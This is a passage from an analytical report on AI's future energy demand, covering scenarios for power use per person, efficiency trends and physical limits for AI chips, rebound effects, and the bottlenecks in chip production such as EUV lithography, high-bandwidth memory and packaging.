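
$100 × 8,760 hours = $876,000 a year
$876,000 × 50,000 ≈ $44 billion a year

His own figure is "more than $50 billion" per person, because he rounds the yearly wage up to nearly a million dollars. He treats this as a lower bound because some people earn over $1,000 an hour and AI systems could learn from more material than a person could read in thousands of years.

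The $50 billion is best read as 438 million hours of skilled work per person per year, about the output of 220,000 full-time employees. Nobody would pay $100 an hour for skilled work once it was so plentiful. Shulman says later in the interview that the price of a lawyer's or doctor's time would fall by tens of thousands of times or more relative to the price of a piece of toast. People would be much richer, but by far less than the wage figure implies.

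Shulman thinks it more likely than not that a transition of this kind will clearly begin within 20 years. He means the start of rapid growth, which could end well before power use reaches a million watts per person.

| Scenario | Power per person | World total | Relative to electricity generated in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses agents as Hausfather does | 125 W | 1.0 TW | 0.28 times |
| Everyone has Huang's token budget | 2.1 kW | 18 TW | 5 times |
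| Everyone has a dedicated GPU | 1.2 to 2.4 kW | 10 to 20 TW | 3 to 5 times |
| Everyone has Shulman's energy budget | 1,000 kW | 8,200 TW | 2,200 times |

If data centers' average power draw of 55 GW kept growing by 17% a year, it would reach 1 TW in about 19 years, 18 TW in 37 years and 8,200 TW in 76 years.

### Whether anyone would want so much

One objection is that people couldn't use this much computing. In *Compute at Scale*, Mayne compares compute to a highway system, which a country builds in one large effort and then extends only as needed. He notes that nobody can watch more than one TV show at a time. He expects the need for compute to be far higher than that limit on attention implies, but not infinite. He guesses that about 1,000 times today's compute would feel "magical" and finds it hard to imagine what anyone would do with more. If AI now draws around 20 GW, 1,000 times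 as much computing at today's efficiency would need 20 TW, which is close to the Huang and Brockman scenarios and about 1/400 of Shulman's.

Human attention is already scarce at the lowest level of use. Hausfather's agents wrote about 13 million tokens in eight weeks, which is roughly 170,000 words a day. Reading that much would take over 11 hours a day at 250 words a minute. He presumably never looked at most of the output, which would have been code, commands and notes. Any use far beyond his would have to consist of work that nobody reads.

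Personal services would also use far less than a million watts per person. Shulman expects people to spend their new wealth on housing, medicine, safety and services that are now out of reach, such as a round-the-clock tutor or nanny for each child. But at his efficiencies, a person with 100 robots and 100 brain-equivalents would use only 12 kW, about 1% of the million watts. The rest would have to power work that doesn't directly serve anyone.

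Research and design could absorb a lot of computing. Huang's keynote included a clip about a tool by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that lets an agent run 100 experiments overnight and keep what works, so a person only needs to look at the winner. An engineer could always ask for more trials of a chip layout, an alloy or a drug, but each extra trial adds less than the one before. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of 100 trials is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above, and the best of a million is 4.9 above, so 10,000 times the computing roughly doubles the gain. The returns are even lower for some problems, such as weather forecasting, where Shulman thinks an economy a trillion times larger might add a week or so to local forecasts.

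Whether companies would build this much computing depends on how much people would pay for it. According to Shulman, each doubling of the world's computing power has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about 15%. At that rate, a thousand times the computing would bring in only four times the revenue, and companies would stop building long before they reached his scenario. He attributes the low figure to the small share of tasks that computers could do, which made extra computing of little use while everything else stayed the same. If AI could do whole jobs, he expects that doubling computing would at least double revenue, as doubling the workforce would. Much of the disagreement depends on this assumption, which the section "What growth models assume about machines, energy and demand" discusses further.

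Companies' behavior in 2026 shows that cost limits AI use per person at today's prices. Early in the year, employees at Meta and OpenAI competed on leaderboards of token use, which suggests that some of the heaviest use was for show. By April, Uber's engineers had used up the company's AI budget for the year, according to a report cited in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June, Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' use and Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) attributes the retreat to costs that rose without a similar rise in productivity.

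These caps are evidence of what work is worth at current prices, but weaker evidence of what would happen if prices fell a hundredfold. Past experience suggests a rebound, with use growing as prices fall. Hausfather notes in The Climate Brink that AI chips do about 150 times as much computing per joule as in 2016, yet AI's electricity use has kept rising.

Shulman's main answer to the objection is that most of the output would go into further production. In his scenario, robots and factories build more robots, factories and solar panels until they run out of land, materials or room for waste heat. Most of the million watts per person would power this industry, and the per-person figure is only a way of expressing the total. This explains where the energy would go, but only partly why anyone would use it. People build factories to sell the products or to gain the power that comes with ownership,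 so energy use would still ultimately depend on what people want.

Rivalry between states gives them a reason to expand energy and compute use that doesn't depend on consumer demand. Shulman calculates that an industrial base that doubled 12 times in a year would grow 4,096-fold, and argues that a country a year or two behind might be militarily helpless. The leading country could also claim resources in the oceans and in space, and keep its advantage after others had caught up in technology. Each government would have to consider what its rivals were building before deciding that it had enough. Shulman contrasts nuclear power, which many countries restricted with little harm to their security, with nuclear weapons, which the great powers all built.

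Wiblin countered that people who had become ten or a hundred times richer within a few years would have more to lose and might prefer a slower, safer transition. He added that better monitoring could help governments keep agreements with one another. Shulman replied that fear of rivals would push each country to keep going, but that the great powers could slow down significantly if they found a way to limit that fear. He also thought a very rich society might choose to leave the oceans empty and move its industry into space. He had "reasonable hope" that the world would not go at maximum speed, but gave no probability for a slowdown.

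## How far the energy needed per unit of AI work can fall

The energy AI uses per unit of work has been falling quickly because chips do more arithmetic per joule, newer models need less computing for the same ability, and companies run them with less waste. If the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, today's servers are about 20 times less energy-efficient than the brain, but silicon chips could probably improve enough to surpass it. Total energy use has still risen because the amount of AI work has grown faster than efficiency.

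### Chips

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has grown about 40% a year, doubling every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The H100 performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP per joule.

At 40% a year, efficiency would rise 29-fold in ten years, much less than the 150-fold gain since 2016 that Hausfather cites. The difference probably comes from precision, which is how many bits a chip uses for each number. A chip can do many more 4-bit operations per second than 16-bit ones, but less accurately. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* corrects for this by multiplying operations by bits. On that measure, Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of its P100 from 2016. The P100 drew 300 W and the GB300 draws up to 1,400 W, so the gain per joule is about 43-fold. Counting each 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit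 one would multiply that by four, to around 170.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) criticizes "Huang's law" on the same grounds. This popular measure of Nvidia's progress mixes 16-bit and 4-bit figures, which nearly doubles the apparent rate. In the paper's own data, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and power draw every 15 years, so work per joule doubled about every 1.6 years. That is faster than Epoch AI's trend, but other comparisons show slower gains. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the B200 of 2024 does about three times as much work per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. According to the same guide, most of the easy gains from lower precision are gone, since common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

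Manufacturers claim much larger gains. S&P Global (2026), a financial data company, reports Nvidia's claim that its new Rubin chips will do 10 times as much work per watt as the current Blackwell generation. Nvidia also claims gains of up to 50 times for Blackwell over the H100's generation, once software and the links between chips are included. But in S&P Global's example of a training cluster, 2,000 Blackwell chips using 4 MW replace 8,000 older ones using 15 MW, which cuts power use by a factor of less than four.

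### Cheaper models

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. They combined the test scores of 179 models into one scale of ability. Among models built with the same recipe, multiplying the training compute by e (about 2.7) raised ability by 0.168 points on average. Leading models gained 0.297 points a year more than their extra compute explained, and

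e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain because it rests on three families of Meta's Llama models, whose results vary so much that the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. S&P Global cites an older estimate that the requirement has halved every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold reduction each year.

Both estimates are about training, and a model that is more efficient to train isn't necessarily more efficient to run. The nearest evidence on running models is the price per token at equal performance, which fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. But electricity is less than 1% of the price of a token, so competition or cheaper chips could account for much of the fall.

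### Better serving

Google reported that the energy used by the median text prompt to its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in one year, to 0.24 Wh in May 2025 (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). The estimate is based on the measured power of the machines that served the app and includes processors, memory, idle machines and cooling. Counting little besides the working AI chips, as most earlier studies did, would have given 0.10 Wh.

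Google's energy-saving methods include batching and caching, which are important for agents, and speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model only checks them. Google also processes prompts on one set of chips and generates answers on another, so that it can tune each set for its job.

More efficient serving can't explain the whole 33-fold fall. The figure covers whichever models and chips Google used at the time, so it includes any switch to smaller models or newer chips. The starting point also looks high. The fall implies that the median prompt used about 7.9 Wh in 2024, while the outside estimates that Elsworth and colleagues list include 3 Wh for a GPT-3.5 prompt and 0.3 Wh for a GPT-4o prompt. Google probably ran its app inefficiently at first, so part of the fall can't be repeated.

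The same may apply to Nvidia's claim, reported by DataCenterNews Asia Pacific, that software alone raised performance per watt up to fivefold in a month on the model DeepSeek V4. The biggest savings presumably come soon after a model's release, before engineers have tuned the software for it.

Some of the possible energy savings in running AI models have a clear limit. The best data centers use about 10% more electricity than their computers alone, compared with 50 to 100% more in older buildings, and this overhead can't fall below zero. S&P Global puts typical GPU utilization at 30 to 40%, with a target of 70 to 80%. Reaching that target would about double the work done per chip but save less than half the energy per unit of work, because idle chips draw less power than busy ones.

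The three yearly rates (1.4 for chips, 6 for models, 33 for serving) overlap, because Google's 33-fold figure for serving already includes part of the gains from chips and models. Multiplying them would give a 280-fold improvement each year, which counts some of the same savings more than once.

### The distance to the brain

A recent server might perform 30 PFLOP/s (3 × 10^16 FLOP/s) while drawing 12 kW. Compared with a brain-equivalent running on the brain's 20 W:

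server: 3 × 10^16 ÷ 12,000 W = 2.5 × 10^12 FLOP per joule
brain: 10^15 ÷ 20 W = 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule

The brain is 20 times more efficient than these servers. A megawatt runs 83 of them, or about 2,500 brain-equivalents. At the brain's own efficiency, a megawatt would run 50,000, the number Shulman used. The figure given for H100s, 700 brain-equivalents, is lower because those chips date from 2022 and the calculation included the overhead of the building.

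The figure for the brain's computing power is the weak point. It usually comes from Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, but that estimate could quite possibly be a hundred times too high or too low.

| FLOP/s to match one brain | Brain's FLOP per joule | Brain's efficiency relative to the server | Brain-equivalents per MW today | Time for chips to catch up at 40% a year |
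|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 0.2 times | 250,000 | Already ahead |
| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 20 times | 2,500 | 9 years |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 2,000 times | 25 | 23 years |

If the low figure is right, servers are already more energy-efficient than the brain, and Shulman's million watts per person would run five times as many brain-equivalents as he supposed. If the high figure is right, the same million watts would run 25 brain-equivalents today.

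The power use of actual agents provides a check that doesn't depend on the brain's FLOP/s. At Hausfather's rate, an agent running nonstop draws about 220 W, 11 times as much as a brain, so a megawatt would run about 4,500 agents. This comparison is also uncertain, because an agent may do far more or far less than a person in an hour, depending on the task.

### Physical floors

The lowest floor comes from thermodynamics. A bit can be 0 or 1, and erasing it puts it in the same state whichever it was before. The device then has fewer possible states, so its entropy falls, and the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy in the form of heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum in 1961. It is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature:

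1.38 × 10^-23 J/K × 300 K × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 J per erased bit

Cooling the computer would lower this figure, but the refrigerator would use at least as much energy as the computer saved.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, convert the Landauer limit into FLOP per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits. They round this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps, which gives about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, or 12 million times the server's efficiency. A reversible computer could in principle do better because it avoids erasing information.

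No ordinary chip will get close. Near the limit, random thermal motion would keep flipping the bits, and storing them reliably probably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy, according to Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. (CMOS is the standard technology for silicon chips.)

Moving data takes even more energy than arithmetic. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu list about 150 femtojoules (fJ, or 10^-15 J) for one 16-bit operation, 600 fJ to send a single bit across a chip, and 5,000 fJ to read a single bit from the main memory beside it. Fetching one 16-bit number from that memory takes as much energy as more than 500 operations. An H100 uses about 700 fJ per FLOP in total even at its rated peak performance, so only about a fifth of its energy goes to arithmetic.

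Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's chips doubled only about every 3.3 years, less than half as fast as their arithmetic speed. This is bad for agents, which spend much of their energy reading long contexts from memory. The newest chips may be starting to correct the imbalance. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The agent figure comes from an index that also takes account of memory and the links between chips.

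The energy needed to charge a wire is hard to reduce. It depends on the wire's length, its capacitance per centimeter and the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but capacitance per centimeter has barely changed since 2007. Lowering the voltage would help most, since halving it cuts the energy to a quarter. But today's chips run at about 0.7 V, and transistors leak too much current and switch unreliably if the voltage falls too far.

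To estimate the efficiency limit of silicon chips, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu set a range for how far each of these quantities could fall and sampled combinations at random. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The size of a multiplier circuit grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation takes about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, which lowers the limit to 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP per joule. That is 207 times the H100's efficiency and 116 times the server's. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way.

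| | FLOP per joule | Relative to the server | Brain-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip (2022) | 1.4 × 10^12 | 0.6 | 1,400 |
| Recent server | 2.5 × 10^12 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Human brain, at 10^15 FLOP/s | 5 × 10^13 | 20 | 50,000 |
| Estimated limit of present silicon | 2.9 × 10^14 | 116 | 290,000 |
| Landauer limit, 8-bit | 3 × 10^19 | 12 million | 30 billion |

At its limit, silicon could be about six times as energy-efficient as the brain if the brain performs 10^15 FLOP/s, but only one-seventeenth as efficient if the brain performs 10^17. If chips' energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, they would reach that limit in about 14 years.

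The estimate is probably a little optimistic, because it counts only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits and leaves out moving data to and from memory. It also assumes that chips keep their present design, so it does not cover optical links, computing inside memory or reversible logic.

S&P Global reports that Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, has a roadmap to a 10,000-fold gain in performance per watt by 2040. If the starting point is a 2018 chip that performed about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, the target is about 4 × 10^15, more than ten times the central estimate for silicon. Either the roadmap includes savings from software and lower precision, or it needs a different kind of chip.

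### How much room software has

Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, estimate that chips could become about 100 times more energy-efficient with present technology, based on work by Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu. They estimate that chips could improve about a million times at the Landauer limit, and that software could improve about 10 trillion times.

The software estimate compares AI training with human learning. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years (about 10^9 seconds) performs 10^24 FLOP. Davidson and colleagues assumed that GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, by extending the growth in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If that model were about as good as a person, its training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. They add another 4 to 12 because the brain itself is far from optimal. People spend little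 of their lives in focused study and often learn from poor material, and evolution had to build brains within tight biological constraints. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

Davidson and colleagues call this a rough research note, and most of their total comes from the 4 to 12 powers of ten, which they judged rather than measured. The first step is also out of date. Ostrovsky's round figure for training recent leading models is about 10^26 FLOP. If those models are about as capable as Davidson and colleagues expected GPT-6 to be, software has already achieved three of the first step's five powers of ten, leaving 6 to 14 in total. If the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s is off by a factor of 100, the total would shift by another two powers of ten.

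Even if the figure of 13 powers of ten were correct, it would apply to training. Power use per person depends more on the minimum computing needed to run a capable model, which that figure doesn't measure.

### Rebound

If people did only the work in the earlier scenarios, chips as efficient as the brain would make most of those scenarios easy to power. Everyone could use agents as Hausfather does for 50 GW, slightly less than all data centers draw now, instead of 1.0 TW.

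However, cheaper computing tends to attract more use. In the extreme case, known as the Jevons paradox, greater efficiency raises total consumption. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that coal use had soared after steam engines became more efficient. S&P Global argues that AI is following the same pattern.

Whether it does depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that efficiency doubles and the price of computing halves with it. With an elasticity of ε, use rises by a factor of 2^ε, each unit takes half the energy, and total energy use changes by a factor of

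2^ε ÷ 2 = 2^(ε − 1).

At an elasticity of 0.7, energy use falls by 19%. At 1.2 it rises by 15%. The threshold is 1.

This assumes that the price falls as fast as the energy per unit, but electricity is only a small part of the price. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that running a $30,000 H100 for five years uses about $3,000 of electricity, or 9% of the combined cost. A chip that only saved electricity would barely lower the price, so total energy use would rise only if the price elasticity of demand for AI exceeded 11, which is very unlikely.

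Epoch AI's guide to chips finds that the watts drawn per dollar spent on AI chips have stayed roughly flat, because computing per dollar and computing per watt have improved at about the same rate. In practice, the threshold is therefore close to 1, and AI's energy use rises whenever total spending on chips does.

If each doubling of computing power raised the industry's revenue by 15%, as Shulman's historical figure suggests, the price per unit must have fallen by 42% each time, which implies a rough elasticity of 1.25. That is just above the threshold, though some of the extra revenue came from general economic growth rather than lower prices.

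Recent growth has been much faster. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Efficiency is improving 1.4-fold a year, so the power draw of new chips is rising by about 80% a year. Not all of this growth is rebound, because models have also become more capable, which would raise demand even at a constant price. S&P Global expects efficiency gains to cut the extra capacity companies need by tens of percent, but not to stop the growth.

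### A test in an energy-economy model

Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, added an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), which links the economy to energy supply, land use and emissions. They ran it for the US up to 2050. The model calculates AI's electricity use each year by multiplying the amount of computing, which depends on prices and incomes, by the energy per FLOP.

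The baseline projection keeps efficiency fixed at about 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP per joule. This is 1/200 of the server's figure, partly because it covers the whole system and partly because the projection doubles the energy per FLOP to match recorded electricity use. At this efficiency, AI uses 420 TWh a year by 2030 and 830 TWh by 2050, roughly 10% of US electricity.

Kim and colleagues also ran two cases in which efficiency improves. In the Slow case, it improves by about 180% per decade, or 11% a year. In the Rapid case, it doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, or 34% a year. Electricity use is below the baseline in both cases, and so far below it in the Rapid case that they call the result implausible and treat it as a stress test.

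But an improvement of 34% a year is slightly slower than the trend Epoch AI finds for real chips. AI's electricity use has risen sharply during that trend, and the IEA estimates that use by AI-focused data centers rose 50% in 2025. If a realistic rate of improvement produces an implausible result, the model's assumptions about demand are probably too low.

One of those assumptions is a price elasticity of 0.7 in both efficiency cases. That is below the threshold, so better efficiency is bound to reduce electricity use. Kim and colleagues also tried elasticities from 0.2 to 1.2, and electricity use changed by no more than 5%. But they held efficiency fixed in that test, so computing never got cheaper in the way that causes rebound, and the small change doesn't show that AI users ignore prices.

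Income matters far more in the model. The baseline assumes an income elasticity of 2.5, meaning that AI computing grows 2.5% for each 1% of income growth. In the review draft of *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity*, raising this to 3.5 increases mid-century electricity use by about 150%, and lowering it to 1.6 cuts it by 56%. Demand growth outweighs efficiency gains at moderate income elasticities in the Slow case, but only at very high ones in the Rapid case.

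If incomes grow 2% a year and the income elasticity of demand for AI computing is 2.5, demand grows 5% a year before any effect of falling prices. Even in the Slow case, efficiency improves more than twice as fast, at 11% a year. But sales of AI computing power are growing 150% a year, far faster than any efficiency trend for chips.

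## How fast AI chips can be produced

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that pace, the world would have 10 billion H100-equivalents in about six years, a little over one per person. Chipmakers will probably fall behind that pace before then, because they would need more memory and more of the machines that print advanced chips than current plans would provide.

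### Current output and stock

The AI computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI found in October 2026. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as Nvidia's H100 reached the market just after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which did not yet appear in the company's sales for the quarter ending in July. There is no sign of a slowdown in Google's own AI chips. Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled the computing power it shipped from one quarter to the next, reaching the equivalent of 2 million H100s, because it shipped 65% more chips and the newer ones were more powerful, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

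Nvidia alone had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and it accounted for about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity:

13 million ÷ 0.66 ≈ 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025
20 million × 2.5 ≈ 50 million at the end of 2026

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) reported a direct count of "more than 15 million", which would put today's stock nearer 40 million. The count leaves out smaller chip designers and does not subtract retired chips. An error of this size matters little, because three months of growth would make up for it.

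When a stock grows at a constant continuous rate g, current output per year is g times the stock. For 2.5-fold growth a year, g is 0.92, so output is now about 45 million H100-equivalents a year.

### Lithography machines

A lithography machine uses light to print a chip's pattern onto a wafer, a silicon disc 30 cm across. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that can print with it. Each costs $300 to $400 million, according to Dylan Patel in the March 2026 podcast interview *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Patel heads SemiAnalysis, which sells research on the chip industry.

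ASML's growth is slow largely because its machines are hard to build. A laser hits each falling droplet of tin three times, and the tin gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers (nm, billionths of a meter). About 18 mirrors guide the light to a stencil and then onto the wafer. The stencil and the wafer move in opposite directions at up to nine times the acceleration of gravity, yet successive layers must line up to within about 3 nm. ASML builds each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer in several planes, then rebuilds and tests it there, which takes many months.

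ASML depends on more than 10,000 suppliers. The German company Zeiss makes the optics, and Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people there do this work, all of them highly specialized. He also thinks most suppliers expect less demand than the AI companies do. The suppliers have lived through booms and busts, so each plans for a little less than its customer asks for, and the shortfall grows along the supply chain.

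ASML's production plans have grown. The company expected to have capacity for about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 and about 85, or 30% more, in 2027 (ASML, 2026). Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors that 65 would be over 50% more than in 2025 and that some customers already wanted to order for 2029 and 2030 (transcript, *ASML Holding NV*). The company is also looking into a further increase for 2028 and hopes to avoid building new clean rooms (Webull, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

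### Wafer fabrication

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Building a fabrication plant, or fab, takes two to three years, while Amazon has built a data center in eight months. A fab needs a large, nearly dust-free clean room before any equipment can go in, and the equipment has long delivery times. Patel called clean rooms the biggest limit on wafer output in 2026 and 2027, according to the investment platform Longport. Once a fab is running, making a 3-nm wafer takes thousands of steps, including about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of which use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

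TSMC is spending more to expand. *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* (Lapedus, 2026) quotes a TD Cowen analyst who estimated TSMC's investment at $56 to $60 billion in 2026, $80 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2028. The analyst also estimated that TSMC would get 38 of ASML's 88 EUV machines in 2027, though it wanted about 45. TSMC is also converting some older production lines in Taiwan to 3 nm.

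So far, AI companies have also been able to get wafers by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. The four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used only 10 to 12% of the world's 3-nm to 5-nm wafers in 2025, by two Epoch AI estimates, and Apple alone probably used more 3-nm wafers than all four combined.

That reserve is smaller than it looks, because the new chips need the newest process. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes 55,000 wafers at 3 nm and 6,000 at 5 nm. At that rate, filling the 20 GW of data-center capacity he expected the US to add in 2026 with Rubin chips would take 1.1 million 3-nm wafers. The world made about 1.4 million in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

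Older fabs could provide some extra capacity. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that at equal precision Nvidia's B100 is only about three times as fast at arithmetic as the A100, a 7-nm chip from 2020. Dylan Patel replied that the difference is much larger on real models. He thought companies might return to 7 nm if computing became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity, but probably not on a large scale.

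### Memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the processor and feeds it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. The four US designers bought about 90% of the supply in 2025, up from 66% in 2024. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52% to 63% of their spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* reported that all three suppliers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. New plants are slow to arrive here too, and *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, by the newsletter writer upcurious, mentions one that will not produce wafers until the second half of 2028.

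The shortage reaches other buyers because HBM and ordinary memory (DRAM) are made from the same kind of wafer. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is rising towards four, according to upcurious. The newsletter also reports a 40 to 70% rise in contract prices for DRAM. The companies that make memory for AI chips also supply smartphone, car and game console makers, and demand for AI chips drove up prices in all three industries in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

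US export rules have mostly changed who gets high-bandwidth memory (HBM). After the US restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, American chip designers bought the supply that Chinese customers would have taken. The rules probably reduced chip output in China. SemiAnalysis projected that the country would ship fewer AI chips in 2026 than in 2025, mainly for lack of HBM, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, a 2025 essay by Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project. The rules also left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips that it had made for China and could not sell. The H20 is so much slower than the H100 that these equaled only about 100,000 H100s, or roughly 1% of the world's stock at the time.

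### Packaging, servers and data centers

Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a thin slice of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC does this for nearly all leading AI chips. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging limited production more than any other step, and the four designers used 98 to 99% of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and their share fell to about 84% by the end of 2025.

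| End of year | Packaging capacity (wafers per month) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 |
| 2026 (estimate) | 90,000 to 110,000 |

Packaging capacity grew about fivefold in two years. Packaging is much simpler than making the chips, so this is a poor guide to how quickly fabs can grow, but it suggests that a shortage can end quickly when the equipment is easy to get.

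A chip goes on sale roughly ten weeks after TSMC finishes its logic wafer. Server makers such as Foxconn then build the chips into racks, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips are running in a data center six weeks to six months after they go on sale. Dean and Dwarkesh Patel estimate that a data center of a gigawatt or more takes about two years to build, which is longer than Amazon's fastest but shorter than most fabs.

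They think labor may become the worst shortage in construction. A 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas, employed over 5,000 people, so 100 GW would take about 417,000 workers at the same ratio. The US has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers. "How fast power plants and grids can be built" covers the electricity these sites need.

### Which step will set the limit in 2030

Dylan Patel expects lithography to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029. He starts from the number of times an EUV machine has to expose a wafer. Each 3-nm wafer needs 20 exposures, so 55,000 wafers need 1.1 million, and the other wafers and the memory bring the total for a gigawatt to about 2 million. A machine exposes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

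75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year
2 million ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines

He rounds this to three and a half machines running for a year per gigawatt of chips. He counts 250 to 300 machines in use before 2026 and expects about 700 by the end of 2030, enough for 200 GW a year if they made only AI chips.

Current growth would reach that ceiling at about the same time. The power that new chips draw is rising about 1.8-fold a year. If annual US additions grew at that rate from 20 GW in 2026, they would reach about 210 GW in 2030. If half the machines kept making chips for phones, computers and other products, AI would hit the limit in 2029.

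The ceiling is probably somewhat higher than 200 GW. Patel assumed that ASML would make 80 machines in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by 2030. If ASML instead raised output 30% every year, the total would reach about 860 machines in 2030, or 245 GW. For simplicity, he also left out improvements in the machines' speed. But at 1.8-fold growth a year, even doubling the ceiling would delay reaching it by only about 14 months.

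Memory could remain the tighter limit. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 170,000 DRAM wafers, so 200 GW would take 34 million. Upcurious puts AI's share of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026 at 20%. If that share supplies 20 GW of chips at the same rate, the world makes about 17 million wafers a year, half of what 200 GW would need. This estimate is very rough because most chips sold in 2026 are older than Rubin and have different amounts of memory per gigawatt.

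### Years to 10 billion

Brockman's goal of a GPU for every person took 10 billion chips. With H100-equivalents as the unit, that is 200 times the present stock. If S is the present stock, F is present output per year and g is the growth rate of output, the stock after t years is

S + F × (e^(gt) − 1)/g.

With S at 50 million and F at 45 million, the stock reaches 10 billion in 5.8 years if output grows 2.5-fold a year, and in 11 years if it grows 1.5-fold. At constant output it would take about 220 years if chips never wore out, but if they lasted five years, the stock would level off at 225 million and never reach 10 billion.

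Converting these paths into wafers requires the number of H100-equivalents in a gigawatt. By Epoch AI's figures, a gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200 chips from 2024 provides about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Two more years of 40% annual efficiency gains would give about 2.4 million for Rubin. The table applies Patel's figures for wafers and machines per gigawatt to the last year of each path, when output is highest. The lower figure in each range assumes that efficiency keeps rising 40% a year and that a gigawatt of later chips still needs as many wafers as a gigawatt of Rubin. The higher figure assumes no improvement on Rubin.

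| Growth of output | Years to 10 billion | H100-equivalents made in the last year | Logic wafers in the last year | EUV machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 5.8 | 6.0 billion | 26 to 150 million | 1,500 to 8,800 |
| 1.5-fold a year | 11 | 3.4 billion | 2.4 to 85 million | 140 to 4,900 |
| None | 220 | 45 million | Up to 1.1 million | Up to 66 |

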